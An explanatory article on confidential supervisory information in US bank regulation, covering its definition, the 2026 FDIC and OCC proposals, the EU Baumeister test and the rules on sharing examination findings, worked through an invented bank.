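# Confidential supervisory information: who may disclose a bank regulator's findings, and whether AI test findings should be treated the same way

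## What bank examiners find and why it is kept secret

Confidential supervisory information (CSI) is the non-public information that a US bank regulator creates or obtains through supervising a bank, together with anything derived from it. It includes the examiners' report on the bank, the ratings in that report and most letters between the bank and the regulator. The bank keeps copies of these documents and has to act on them, but with limited exceptions it may not tell outsiders what they contain. Shareholders, large depositors, insurers and banks considering a merger with it would often like to know. Governments have more recently begun to test advanced AI models, and they face a similar question about who may disclose what the testers find. Bank regulators have dealt with this question for much longer, and in 2026 they are revising some of their rules on it.

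### Which agency examines which bank

A US bank gets its charter, or licence to operate, from either the federal government or a state. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury, charters and examines the federal institutions, which are national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches of foreign banks. A state-chartered bank has two supervisors, its state's banking department and one federal agency. The Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, supervises the "state member banks" that have joined the Federal Reserve System. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, supervises those that have not joined. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) also examines banks with more than $10 billion in assets, whatever their charter, for compliance with federal consumer law.

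The Federal Reserve also supervises the holding companies that own most large banks. The Fed's Vice Chair for Supervision notes in a speech, *Modernizing supervision and regulation* (Bowman, 2026), that a statute requires the Fed in this work to rely as far as possible on the examinations that a subsidiary bank's own supervisor has already done.

Example Bank, an invented institution, is the running case. It is a state-chartered member of the Federal Reserve System with $20 billion in assets and shares listed on a stock exchange. By the size classes Bowman describes, it is too big to be a community bank (the line is $10 billion) and far too small to be a large one ($100 billion). The Federal Reserve Board in Washington makes the rules for it, and staff of a regional Reserve Bank examine it. Those staff now work under *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, a memo in which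 Guynn and Williams (2026), the heads of the Board's supervision division, tell them to examine state member banks jointly with the state agency. The CFPB examines the bank separately, so three agencies hold findings about it.

### The examination and its results

Bank examiners have a legal right to see a bank's books, including things no outside analyst can see, such as individual loan files or the assumptions behind a forecast of cash needs. They start by sending the bank a letter and planning what they will cover, and they finish with a management meeting and a written report of examination. Guynn and Williams want no material difference between the criticisms made at that meeting and those in the report.

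Bank examinations are usually 12 months apart. An interim rule of September 2026, announced in the Federal Reserve's *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks* (2026), lets more community banks go 18 months between examinations. Law360's *Regulators Expand Examination Cycle For More Banks* reports that nearly 200 banks may benefit. Example Bank is too large to qualify.

The report includes the bank's CAMELS rating, which covers capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners score each component from 1 (best) to 5, then give the bank a composite score on the same scale. The composite is a judgement, not an average. Guynn and Williams tell examiners to weigh each component by how much it matters to the particular bank, and to stop giving management more weight than the rest. A composite of 1 or 2 means the bank is sound.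 A 3 means examiners have found weaknesses that call for more than ordinary supervision, and a 4 or 5 means the bank's survival may be in question. Examiners downgraded Example Bank from 2 to 3 in its latest report.

The federal agencies share this scale through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC). On 4 December 2026 the FFIEC (2026) announced the scale's first comprehensive revision in 30 years, which keeps the six components and ties the scores more closely to factors that materially affect a bank's financial condition. The council can only recommend the revision, and each agency still has to adopt it. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026), the head of the OCC said the same day that his examiners would keep using the old version until the OCC adopted the new one.

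Besides the scores, the report lists matters requiring attention (MRAs), which are written findings that the bank must correct but are not formal enforcement orders. Since April 2026, Federal Reserve staff can issue an MRA on safety and soundness grounds only if they determine in good faith that the bank has a deficiency that has already done significant harm to its financial condition, or that would create "a significant probability of significant harm" if the bank did not fix it in time. Good faith requires enough evidence to make that determination plausible. Staff record lesser shortcomings as non-binding "supervisory observations", and by default they do the same with a deficiency that the bank finds itself and promptly starts to fix.

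Example Bank has four MRAs, one of them on liquidity, meaning its ability to pay out cash when depositors and other creditors want it. Guynn and Williams give two examples of losses that would clearly count as significant harm. The one that fits this case is a loss that causes a significant outflow of cash or other liquid assets within a short period. They also require examiners to describe the deficiency plainly enough that a typical bank employee can see what is wrong and what a fix would look like. Once the bank has fixed the problem, its internal audit department checks the work, and examiners should normally rely on that check and close the matter.

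Since 2 November 2026, examiners at the OCC and the FDIC have worked under a differently worded joint rule, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026). They may issue a matter requiring attention (MRA) for a practice that departs from generally accepted standards of prudence and has done, or could reasonably be expected to do, material harm to the bank's finances. They may also issue one for an actual violation of banking law. Both tests tend to reduce the number of MRAs about paperwork and raise the share about problems that could really hurt the bank. This also affects secrecy, because an outsider who learns of an MRA now can less easily dismiss it as a complaint about documentation than some years ago.

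According to Bowman, a CAMELS rating can affect what a bank pays the FDIC for deposit insurance, what it pays for liquidity funding, and whether regulators treat its applications favourably. The board of directors also uses it to judge the managers. For Example Bank, the drop to 3 may mean higher premiums and more difficulty getting approval to buy another bank. Outsiders may notice that a merger never gets started, but nobody at the bank is allowed to tell them that the rating is the reason.

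### Three layers of law

Several bodies of law govern the secrecy of examination findings. One applies when a journalist writes to the Federal Reserve for Example Bank's liquidity finding, another when a credit analyst telephones the bank's treasurer for it, and a third when a shareholder who is suing the bank demands it in court.

The journalist is relying on the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives anyone a right to the records of federal agencies unless an exemption applies. The exemption for banking is Exemption 8. The Federal Reserve Board's version, in eCFR's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (2026), covers any matter "contained in or related to examination, operating, or condition reports" that a state or federal supervisor of financial institutions prepares or uses. The Board normally has 20 working days to answer a request, and the journalist has 90 days to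 appeal against a refusal. Exemption 8 lets the agency withhold records but doesn't affect the bank's duties, since FOIA gives nobody a right to a private company's records. Congress amended FOIA in 2016, and the Board's rule now allows it to withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees harm to an interest the exemption protects, or if some other law forbids release.

The agency's regulation determines what the treasurer may tell the analyst. For the Fed, that is part 261 of title 12 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Under section 261.20(a), all CSI "remains the property of the Board", and nobody who holds it may disclose it "without the prior written permission of the General Counsel" unless the regulation provides otherwise. (How much the word "property" adds when the document is in the bank's own files is disputed.) The exceptions allow disclosure to the bank's directors and staff,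 its lawyers and auditors, and some others, but not to credit analysts, so the treasurer has to decline.

Community Banking Connections' *Confidential Supervisory Information Disclosure Rules* (2013), an article in a Federal Reserve publication for small banks, suggests that a bank receiving that telephone call point the caller to what is already public, such as its quarterly regulatory reports, its securities filings and any formal enforcement actions. The article also warns that when federal and state examiners work jointly, both agencies own the report, and the bank needs written permission from both before showing it to anyone not already allowed to see it. For a joint report, Example Bank would therefore need the state agency's written permission as well as a letter from the Board's General Counsel.

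The shareholder can ask a judge to order the production of documents. In a lawsuit, a banking agency can resist disclosure of its supervisory opinions under the bank examination privilege, a doctrine developed by the courts. The privilege belongs to the agency, so Example Bank cannot waive it, even if disclosure would help its defence. The privilege is also qualified, so a court can order disclosure if the need for the document outweighs the harm.

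People confuse these layers partly because the agencies define one in terms of another. The Federal Reserve's definition of CSI starts from Exemption 8. A rule the OCC proposed in August 2026 would define CSI by reference to both Exemption 8 and the bank examination privilege, which it reaches through a separate FOIA exemption for privileged government memoranda (OCC, 2026). But success or failure under one layer does not determine the result under another. The Board requires a litigant who has requested a report under FOIA to make a separate request to its General Counsel before seeking the report through a court. If the Board releases one bank's old report to a journalist, it keeps the right to withhold a similar one. It also waives no privilege when it gives Example Bank its report under the regulation.

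### The reasons for secrecy

The standard account of Exemption 8's purpose comes from *Consumers Union v. Heimann*, which the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit decided in 1978. Consumers Union wanted OCC records on how well banks were complying with the Truth in Lending Act, which requires lenders to disclose the cost of credit. The court found two purposes in the exemption's history. Congress wanted to keep banks secure, because publishing an examiner's frank criticism might start a run that the bank's real condition did not justify. It also wanted to protect the working relationship between banks and their supervisors.

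The court let the OCC withhold records about truth in lending, even though releasing them seems unlikely to start a bank run. It reasoned that Congress had written the exemption in very broad terms and that judges should not narrow it. For a long time, then, an agency could win on the wording without showing that either purpose was at stake. The purposes matter more under the foreseeable-harm test of 2016, which requires the agency to connect disclosure with harm to something the exemption exists to protect.

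The fear of a run is most persuasive as a reason for secrecy when a finding concerns liquidity, as Example Bank's does. FDIC insurance covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, for each category of account ownership, so a company that keeps $5 million there for payroll has most of that money uninsured. If the company reads that examiners doubt the bank's ability to meet a surge of withdrawals, it has good reason to move the money, because moving it costs almost nothing and leaving it could cost a great deal. It also knows that other large depositors have read the same news and are making the same calculation. If enough of them leave, the bank must sell assets quickly, perhaps at a loss, and it fails within a week because of a weakness that management could have repaired in six months. This can happen even if the depositors believe the bank is solvent, as long as they expect one another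 to leave.

The other official reason for secrecy is to keep examiners and banks candid, and the OCC's proposal ties this to the first reason. The OCC argues that uncontrolled disclosure could drive away customers, investors and business partners and might lead to runs. Examiners who knew this would hesitate to criticise, and banks would hesitate to share anything the public might take badly.

Examiners do not need a bank's goodwill to see its records, but secrecy can plausibly encourage its staff to volunteer information that nobody would know to ask for, such as a treasurer's private doubt about her own cash forecast. Guynn and Williams's lenient treatment of problems that banks identify themselves assumes that banks will volunteer such information. Banks also have to trust the agencies to protect what they hand over. Sanneh (2026) reported in July, in *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive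 exam data*, that the regulators would limit how they send and store the most sensitive material, use on-site review more, and notify banks of data compromises within 72 hours.

Neither reason applies equally to everything in the files. A current rating or a liquidity finding might well frighten depositors, but a criticism of how the bank words its loan advertisements probably would not. Both reasons also weaken with time. The OCC proposes to release requested records that are at least 25 years old unless a FOIA exemption applies and it also has good cause to withhold them. It reasons that by then most of the people involved will have left and most of the criticisms will no longer apply.

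The main complaint about the system is that secrecy shields the regulator as well as the bank. If an examiner misses a growing liquidity problem, or bullies a bank over something trivial, the evidence is in documents that the public cannot read and the bank is not allowed to share. Senior regulators now make this complaint themselves. Bowman said that the limits on disclosure can "shield abusive supervisory behaviors", and the OCC wrote that its current rules hinder accountability by denying the public the information it needs to understand how the OCC supervises. Bowman was referring to overbearing examiners, but the public has at least as much reason to worry about inattentive ones. In the same speech, Bowman said that unfocused supervision led examiners to overlook or play down the interest-rate and liquidity risks that brought down Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. The OCC's proposal would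 do little about either problem in time to matter. Most of the new disclosure it would allow is to affiliates, business partners and other agencies, while the general public would mainly get access to files that are 25 years old.

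## Deciding whether a document is confidential supervisory information

Before Example Bank's treasurer can decide who may see a document, she has to know whether it contains CSI. The Federal Reserve's definition, in eCFR's *§ 261.2 Definitions*, is only a few sentences long, but it leaves its exclusions to the end. It is easier to apply as four questions:

1. Did the Board or a Reserve Bank create or obtain the information in the course of supervising, investigating or taking enforcement action against an institution? If so, it is CSI unless one of the exclusions in questions 3 and 4 applies.
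2. If not, does the information derive from or relate to something the Board created or obtained in that way, or would it reveal such a thing to a reader? If so, it is also CSI, whoever wrote the document and whoever holds it.
3. Did the bank prepare the document, or have someone prepare it, for the bank's own business purposes? If it did, and the document contains no CSI, the copy in the bank's possession falls outside the definition.
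4. Does a law specifically require publication of the document? If so, it is not CSI. The usual example is a final enforcement order.

In practice it saves time to ask about publication first, because that answer is usually a plain yes or no.

The definition covers information the Board obtains as well as information it creates, so an ordinary bank document becomes CSI in the examiners' files as soon as they collect it. The words "related to" broaden the definition further. Exemption 8 uses the same words, and the OCC cites a 2014 case, *Williams & Connolly v. OCC*, in which a federal court in Washington read them to cover any document "logically connected" to an examination report.

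A document can be CSI without being stamped "confidential". It also remains CSI if someone other than the Board leaks it and a newspaper prints it, because information is "nonpublic" under the Federal Reserve's rule as long as the Board has not publicly disclosed it.

### Two copies of one business plan

Under the business-purpose exclusion, a document can be CSI in the regulator's files while the bank's own copy is not. Suppose Example Bank writes a three-year business plan, keeps it on its own server, and gives the examiners a copy when they ask for one. The Reserve Bank's copy is CSI, but the bank could still show its own copy to a prospective lender. The OCC uses much the same example to explain its proposed rule, reasoning that a bank should not bring its own information under the agency's restrictions merely by sharing it with the agency.

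The Reserve Bank's copy would show an outsider which papers the examiners had collected. It would also reveal a company's private plans, which the agency had the power to demand. The bank's own copy shows nothing about supervision. If giving a document to examiners turned the bank's copy into CSI, a bank that cooperated fully would soon be unable to show its own records to anyone.

The bank still must not reveal that it gave the plan to the examiners. Their request for the plan is a supervisory communication, and so is the letter the bank sent with it. The treasurer may give the lender the plan, but she should not mention that the Federal Reserve has just asked for it.

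A document can be partly CSI, because the definition covers "any portion of a document" that contains or would reveal CSI. If a four-page memo on next year's funding costs has one paragraph about the liquidity MRA, that paragraph is CSI and the rest generally is not. The memo does not qualify for the business-purpose exclusion, which is for documents that include no CSI, but a page on deposit pricing is still not CSI unless it derives from supervision, relates to it or reveals something about it. The bank can therefore delete the paragraph and share the rest, provided that nobody can work out what was removed. If the bank blacks out the paragraph but leaves the heading "Response to examination findings", a reader could infer most of what matters.

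### The 2020 revision

Much of the present wording dates from a revision that took effect on 15 October 2020. The 2019 draft seemed to make a document that a bank wrote for its own purposes CSI, even in the bank's own files, if the document also counted as "created or obtained" for supervision. After commenters objected, the Federal Reserve Board (2020) agreed in the final rule that the draft was unclear, and explained that it did not mean to capture internal business documents merely because the Board's copies of them are CSI.

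The Board also removed "refer to" from the draft, a phrase that would have covered any passage in a bank's documents that referred to CSI. The deletion probably matters little, since the Board's reason was that "contains or would reveal" made the phrase unnecessary. The Board kept "related to" despite a complaint that it was vague, replying that the phrase had always been in the definition and that it knew of no problems with it in practice. That answer is not strong, because a bank that cannot tell whether a document is "related to" a finding will usually withhold the document, and the Board will never hear about it. The OCC has since said that it believes its own broad definition similarly makes banks reluctant to decide for themselves what the rule covers.

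The Board declined to say whether confidential supervisory information includes "business as usual" documents, which a bank creates in response to a finding but which never mention it. A commenter had pointed out that the words "in furtherance of" supervision might cover them. The Board wrote that such documents vary too much for a general answer, and that a bank should discuss each case with its supervisors.

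### Eight documents at Example Bank

The table applies the test to copies that Example Bank holds. It includes a consent order, which is an enforcement order that a bank agrees to, on the assumption that the Federal Reserve later takes formal action over the bank's liquidity and publishes the result.

| Document | Is it CSI? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Report of examination | Yes | The examiners wrote it, and the definition lists such reports as an example |
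| Board minutes discussing an MRA | In part | The passage on the MRA reveals a finding, but a vote on a branch lease does not |
| Liquidity forecast made before the examination | No | The bank made it to run its business, and it has no supervisory content |
| The same forecast, revised to answer the MRA | Doubtful | The bank needs a forecast anyway, but the finding prompted the changes |
| Consultant's remediation plan | Mostly, with doubt about general material | A plan to fix an MRA normally describes the MRA |
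| Email reading "we are a 3" | Yes | It reveals the composite rating |
| Published consent order | No | The law requires publication |
| Press answer denying any supervisory problem | Doubtful | A true denial would reveal something about the findings, while a false one may not |

The minutes are easy to divide when each item of business has its own heading. They are harder to divide when the directors discuss the MRA and then, two items later, vote to hire a head of liquidity risk. The vote looks like ordinary business, but it may reveal what the MRA discussion was about if that discussion is redacted on the same page. The secretary should probably remove both items before the minutes leave the bank.

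The forecast made before the examination is outside the definition only if the bank's treasury department made it for its own use. If staff made it because the examiners' opening letter asked for one, they created it for supervision, and the definition covers it.

The revised forecast is the hardest of the eight cases. Suppose the examiners thought the bank was too optimistic about uninsured depositors, and the treasurer has raised the share she expects to leave in a crisis from 10 to 25 per cent. A bank needs a realistic forecast even if nobody examines it, and the spreadsheet does not mention the Federal Reserve. But the 25 per cent arguably derives from the MRA, and anyone with both versions could work out what the examiners disliked. It seems better to read a clean forecast in daily use as the bank's own business, and the covering note and any comparison of the old and new figures as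 CSI. The Board declined to rule on this kind of document in 2020, so the bank should treat the new forecast as CSI until it has asked its supervisors, and keep it in a separate file from the written reply to the MRA.

The remediation plan very likely contains CSI, even though it looks like a business document because the consultant prepared it for the bank. A plan to correct an MRA nearly always starts by stating what the MRA is. Those passages are CSI, even in the consultant's copy, because the definition applies no matter who has the document. (Separate rules on sharing determine whether the bank may tell the consultant about the finding at all.) It is unclear whether material that the consultant could have written for any bank, such as a model policy for raising emergency funds, is also CSI.

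The timing of the plan also matters. If the bank's own auditors had found the weakness and the bank had hired the consultant before the examination, the plan would remain an ordinary business document even if the examiners later made the same criticism. The fact that the examiners agreed would be CSI, but their agreement would not turn what the bank already knew about its own liquidity into CSI.

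The email is clearly CSI. A director may send it to a fellow director because the rule allows disclosure within the bank, but sending it does not change its status. The consent order is nearly as clear a case, although only the final order may be disclosed freely. The OCC gives the example of an order that, under its rule, remains non-public until both the agency and the bank have signed it. Publishing the order also does not make public the examination report and letters that led to it.

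It is unclear whether the press answer is CSI. If a spokesman for Example Bank tells a reporter that regulators have raised no concerns, he is lying, and it is not clear that a false statement "contains or would reveal" any supervisory information. At a bank with a clean report, the same statement would be true and would reveal the absence of criticism, which is as much a supervisory conclusion as an MRA is. If banks issued the denial when it was true and declined to comment when it was not, reporters would soon learn that "no comment" meant regulators had raised concerns. The spokesman should therefore refuse to discuss supervision whatever the examiners have found. A false denial could also mislead investors, whether or not it counts as CSI.

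### The definitions proposed in 2026

The OCC and the FDIC proposed new definitions in the summer of 2026 and took comments until 5 October. Neither proposal changes the test for Federal Reserve findings. But Example Bank may also hold FDIC documents, and the rule proposed in the FDIC's *Disclosure of Information* (2026) would apply to any insured bank that has FDIC information, whichever agency supervises it. It would not govern how the bank treats another agency's information. The bank therefore needs to check a memo that mixes findings from several agencies against each agency's definition.

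The OCC would for the first time separate CSI from its broader category of non-public OCC information. The remainder would include, for example, confidential details of the OCC's own finances that it had passed to another agency. The OCC's business-purpose exclusion covers information that a bank creates or collects for its own purposes. The information must be in the bank's possession, and the bank must not have prepared it for the OCC, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC or the CFPB in response to their supervisory or enforcement work. It also must not be feedback from those agencies, information about their enforcement activities, or a summary of either. This wording improves on the Federal Reserve's in one respect, because it excludes "information" rather than "documents" and so avoids the puzzle about the memo with one bad paragraph.

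The revised forecast is harder to classify. The treasurer changed it in response to supervision, but she prepared it for the bank, so it may well qualify for the exclusion under the wording of the proposed rule. In explaining that wording, however, the OCC says it wants to keep as CSI whatever a bank creates "in connection with" the agencies' supervisory activities, which would probably include the forecast. If the OCC adopts the rule unchanged, a national bank with the same problem would have a good argument that the forecast is excluded, but it couldn't be certain.

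The FDIC would keep one broad category, "confidential information". It includes any FDIC record that is exempt under FOIA on any ground, not only Exemption 8, and anything that derives from or relates to such a record. One of the FDIC's examples is information about consumer complaints it receives. However, the FDIC's description of its business-purpose exclusion omits the Federal Reserve's condition that the document include no CSI. Read literally, the exclusion would cover a bank's minutes about an FDIC finding, because the bank wrote them for its own purposes and keeps them in its own files. The FDIC almost certainly doesn't intend this, since a bank could then release any finding by retyping it in a memo. The FDIC asked commenters whether the definition should be broader or narrower, and the missing condition would be a good first point to raise.

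Lawyers who advise banks have welcomed the proposals but don't expect them to settle the hard cases. The law firm Simpson Thacher thinks the OCC's definition brings important clarity to a confusing concept. But in *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026), it doubts that either agency's exclusion makes the line much clearer for internal documents that discuss regulatory or compliance issues. The eight documents support that doubt. The report, the email and the order were already easy to classify, and the proposals leave it uncertain how to classify what the bank writes after reading the findings. Another firm, Morrison Foerster, argues in *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026) that the agencies should all adopt the term "confidential supervisory information" within one common framework.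 A shared definition would spare banks some of the duplicate checks, but they would still have to decide what to do with the forecast.

### The European alternative: would disclosure do harm?

All the American definitions depend mainly on where information came from. In *Baumeister* (2018), the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, set out a test based on the effects disclosure would have.

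Phoenix Kapitaldienst was a German investment firm that operated as a Ponzi scheme. Insolvency proceedings began in 2005. Ewald Baumeister, who had lost money in the firm, asked the German financial regulator for a special audit report on it, its auditors' reports, and the regulator's internal papers and correspondence. The regulator refused, and the case reached Germany's Federal Administrative Court, which asked the Court of Justice whether EU law made everything in a supervisor's file confidential.

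The Court held that not everything in a supervisor's file is confidential. The directive on investment firms repeatedly uses the phrase "confidential information" for what authorities may not disclose, and the Court took this to imply that they also hold information that is not confidential. Information in the file is confidential if it is not public and its disclosure is likely to harm the interests of whoever supplied it, the interests of third parties, or the proper working of the supervisory system.

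An authority must apply this test when somebody requests the information, regardless of how it classified the information when it received it. The Court presumes that business secrets at least five years old are no longer secret. A party that wants to keep them secret must show that they are still an essential element of its commercial position or a third party's. The presumption does not apply to information that is confidential for other reasons, such as information about the supervisor's methods and strategy.

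Under this test, Example Bank's current liquidity MRA would almost certainly be confidential, because disclosing it could start a run. The bank's six-year-old plan for pricing deposits probably would not be, although the examiners' method of testing that plan might be. All of these are CSI when they are in the Federal Reserve's files, and the definition has no time limit. The 2026 proposals would relax secrecy for OCC and FDIC records, but only after 25 years.

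The judgment is narrower than this comparison may suggest. The directive was about investment firms, not banks. It sets a minimum of secrecy and gives the public no right of access, so a member state may still choose to protect a supervisor's whole file. The duty the Court was interpreting falls on the authority, its staff, and the auditors and experts it instructs, and the Court did not decide what a supervised firm may say about itself. Three months later, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2018) held that an authority may have to disclose even confidential information to protect the rights of the defence, or for use in civil or commercial proceedings, once the authority or a court has weighed the competing interests.

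In its 2020 revision, the Federal Reserve Board rejected a commenter's related proposal to limit CSI to information that the Board had clearly designated as CSI and believed the public would not properly evaluate or understand. The Board replied that this was inconsistent with Exemption 8 and with the need for candour between banks and examiners, and that nobody could objectively measure what the public would understand.

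The point about measurement is not very persuasive when the agency decides what to release, because it already makes a similar judgement under FOIA's foreseeable-harm test, as European authorities do under theirs. The point is more persuasive when a bank has to decide. An agency answering a request has time and lawyers, and it can compare the file with those of other banks. The treasurer with an analyst on the telephone has none of these, and she can apply a rule about where information came from much more reliably than she can predict how depositors will react to it. Her bank also has a stake in the answer. If it could judge the harm itself, it would tend to find good ratings harmless to disclose and bad ones dangerous.

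## Sharing findings with advisers, merger partners and other authorities

Once the treasurer of Example Bank knows that a document contains CSI, she still has to find out who else may read it. Section 261.21 of the Federal Reserve's rule lists the few people the bank may tell without permission, with different conditions for each. The FDIC and the OCC proposed longer lists in the summer of 2026. Their most important addition is the prospective merger partner, who is not on the Federal Reserve's list.

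### Whom the bank may tell without asking

The rule, as reproduced in eCFR, lets the bank share CSI with its own directors, officers and employees, and with those of its affiliates, when "necessary or appropriate for business purposes". An affiliate is a company that controls the bank, is controlled by it, or has the same owner. Nobody has to sign anything, but the business-purposes condition applies even inside the bank. For example, the head of liquidity risk needs to read the liquidity MRA, but a branch manager normally doesn't.

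The bank may also show CSI to its lawyers and auditors when their work for it makes this necessary or appropriate. It needs no special agreement with them and doesn't have to record what they saw. Outside counsel can therefore read the whole report of examination to advise on the reply. Before the law firm passes the report to a contractor, such as a company that sorts documents, the contractor must agree in writing with the firm to follow the Board's restrictions on disclosure and to use the information only for its work on the bank's behalf.

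Stricter terms apply to the consultant who will write Example Bank's remediation plan. She must have a written contract with the bank and make the same two promises, and the disclosure must be necessary to her services, not just appropriate. The bank must also keep a written account of what it discloses to service providers like her, and give the Board or the Reserve Bank a copy on request. The bank can choose the form of this account, but a useful entry would give the date, the recipient, the passages disclosed and why the recipient needed them. The consultant needs the liquidity MRA but not the other three, so the bank should send her only that part of the report.

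The company that hosts the bank's email is a less obvious recipient. It stores the message reading "we are a 3" on its servers, and some of its engineers could probably open it. The Federal Reserve's rule does not define disclosure, but the OCC proposes a definition for its own rule that includes any action or inaction that "permits access to the information", which would seem to cover email hosting. A cautious bank would treat its technology suppliers as service providers, which requires an agreement and a log entry.

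A bank may also share findings with other supervisors, but this permission covers only findings contained in the bank's own business documents. Suppose CFPB examiners ask Example Bank for board minutes that discuss the liquidity MRA, a Federal Reserve finding. The bank must first ask its main contact at the Reserve Bank, who may agree after determining that the CFPB has a legitimate supervisory or regulatory interest in the information. The same procedure applies to the OCC, the FDIC and the bank's state supervisor. If the CFPB wants the report of examination itself, the bank would need to ask the Board's General Counsel. It is usually simpler for the CFPB to ask the Reserve Bank, which has its own power to share the report.

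### Permission to tell anyone else

A bank that wants to share the information with insurers, credit analysts, possible buyers or job candidates must write to the Board's General Counsel under section 261.23 and explain why. The General Counsel may approve the request only if the intended recipient has shown a "substantial need" for the information that outweighs the need to keep it confidential. Approval must also be consistent with the Board's supervisory responsibilities and policies.

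The rule does not define "substantial", but under it the Board does not normally authorise such disclosures. An applicant who could learn the same facts from the bank's own records will presumably find it hard to show a need for the examiners' version. The General Counsel may attach conditions to an approval and has no deadline for a decision, unlike the Board's staff when they answer a FOIA request. The Board will not release suspicious activity reports, which banks file about possible crimes, or reveal that one exists, in answer to a request of this kind.

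These restrictions can make hiring awkward. Suppose Example Bank offers the job of chief financial officer to someone at another bank. She would like to know about the rating and the four MRAs before she resigns, since she will have to deal with them. Without the General Counsel's permission, the bank can't tell her until she is an employee, and by then she will have left her old job.

### The FDIC and OCC proposals

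The FDIC's current rule is stricter than the Federal Reserve's. A bank needs the FDIC's approval even to show its findings to an outside auditor. The FDIC received about 2,900 disclosure requests between the spring of 2016 and the spring of 2026, and an answer can take up to two weeks on average. It routinely approves many types of request and thinks requiring banks to ask in those cases serves no significant purpose. The OCC already lets banks share findings with their lawyers, their auditors and some consultants, and it received 102 requests related to confidential supervisory information in 2025. The proposals would make both agencies' rules about as permissive as the Federal Reserve's on affiliates and advisers, and more permissive on executives and merger partners.

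In the table, "agreement" means a qualifying confidentiality agreement, the contract that certain recipients would have to sign.

| Recipient | Federal Reserve rule now | FDIC proposal, June 2026 | OCC proposal, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliates | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Lawyers and auditors | Allowed, with no written agreement | Allowed with an agreement | Same terms as other service providers |
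| Other service providers | Contract, written promises and a log | Contract and agreement, no log | US companies only, with a business need, a contract, an agreement and a log |
| Executive candidates | General Counsel's permission | After a job offer, with an agreement | During hiring, one candidate at a time for each post, with an agreement and the approval of the bank's board |
| Merger counterparties | General Counsel's permission | Three insured banks over five years, with agreements; no cap once there is a written merger agreement | Three for each transaction or series of transactions, during good-faith negotiations, with agreements |
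| Trade associations | General Counsel's permission | No provision, only questions to commenters | Non-profit bodies that will combine and anonymise the findings, with an agreement |
| Other agencies | Reserve Bank contact must agree; covers findings in the bank's own business documents | No notice procedure; FDIC must approve | Written notice with a copy; OCC has 15 days to object for the Federal Reserve and FDIC, 30 for other federal agencies |

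The agreement is the main safeguard in both proposals. It must be in writing, be governed by US law, and limit how the recipient uses the information and which of its staff see it. It must also let the agency enforce it in court, even though the agency is not a party. The OCC would also require the recipient to return or destroy the information once the purpose for sharing it has ended, and would require the agreement to say that the OCC must be told of any breach. The FDIC has only asked commenters whether it should require return or destruction, which seems an odd thing to leave open.

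The general tests differ as well. The FDIC would allow disclosure that is necessary or appropriate for business purposes, as the Federal Reserve does. The OCC's draft text allows it when necessary or appropriate "for the efficacy of the supervision process". Selling a bank is plainly a business purpose, but how it helps supervision is less obvious. The OCC argues that a buyer who knows about the examiners' concerns can plan to resolve them. Elsewhere in the same document, the OCC explains its permissions in terms of business need, so a national bank could not be sure which test it had to meet.

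The OCC's proposal would in some respects tighten the rules for lawyers and auditors. It would treat them as service providers, which must be "incorporated in the United States", sign an agreement and appear in the bank's log. Many law firms are partnerships and are not incorporated anywhere. The OCC presumably wants to exclude foreign firms, because it has doubts about data security and about enforcing confidentiality contracts abroad. It could easily write the rule to exclude foreign firms explicitly instead.

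Both proposals would help the candidate for chief financial officer, but the OCC's would help her sooner because she wouldn't have to wait for an offer. Neither covers people the bank is considering as directors. The OCC reasons that directors are less involved in dealing with supervisory problems. This is not very convincing, since directors use the rating to judge the managers who deal with those problems.

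The agencies also disagree about holding companies. The FDIC would let a bank's holding company share findings with its own lawyers, consultants and possible merger partners, on the same terms as the bank. The OCC left this out because it does not supervise holding companies and would be less able to check whether they followed the conditions. It is still considering this for the final rule.

The provision for trade associations could help make examiners more accountable to the public. If 40 national banks each told an association how many MRAs they had and on what subjects, the association could publish the totals, and outsiders could see whether examiners had started to concentrate on liquidity or had stopped asking about it. The association would have at most three months to collect the figures and could not disclose any individual bank's findings. It could also use the figures to lobby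 for its members, so it would have some reason to collect the ones that made examiners look unreasonable. The FDIC's questions to commenters raise other difficulties, such as whether readers could work out which bank a figure came from, and what to do about inaccurate publications.

### Two buyers ask for the rating

Suppose Example Bank is for sale, and two larger banks are interested. Both ask to see its composite rating before they make an offer.

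At present the bank must write to the General Counsel and show that each buyer has a substantial need for the rating. If the examination was conducted jointly with a state agency, the bank also needs that agency's written permission. Until the bank has the approvals it needs, the chief executive must not reveal the rating of 3 or hint at it, for instance by advising a buyer to allow extra time for regulatory approval. He can give the buyers the bank's own records, including the liquidity forecast from before the examination, subject to the usual laws on customers' privacy. A competent buyer could probably tell from these records that the bank would struggle in a run, but could not learn how seriously the examiners take the problem.

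If Example Bank were a state bank supervised by the FDIC, the FDIC's proposal would let it show an FDIC rating to both buyers without asking the FDIC first. Each buyer would have to sign an agreement and give the FDIC a written waiver of any claim arising from the information, including a claim that it was inaccurate. The bank could make only three such disclosures over five years, so if the sale fell through, it could tell only one more potential buyer on these terms. The limit does not apply to a buyer that already has a written merger agreement with the bank, but most buyers would rather know the rating before they sign one.

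The state agency could still prevent the disclosure, because the FDIC's proposal covers only the FDIC's own information. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (2026), which represents the state regulators, warned in its comments to the FDIC that records that appear to belong only to the FDIC, such as joint examination ratings, may contain state findings. It asked for changes to the rule so that banks do not release state information by mistake. Without those changes, Example Bank might see the FDIC's name on the letter, assume the new permission covers all of it, and send both buyers information that partly belongs to the state.

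If Example Bank had a national charter, it would have no state banking supervisor, and the OCC's proposal would be easier to use. The bank would have to be in good-faith negotiations with each buyer, so it could not print the rating in the brochure that opens the sale. Each buyer would sign an agreement and waive its claims against the OCC. The buyer would also acknowledge to the OCC in writing that the examiners did not produce the findings to help the buyer, and that it would do its own investigation. The buyers' American lawyers and consultants could see the rating if they also signed agreements.

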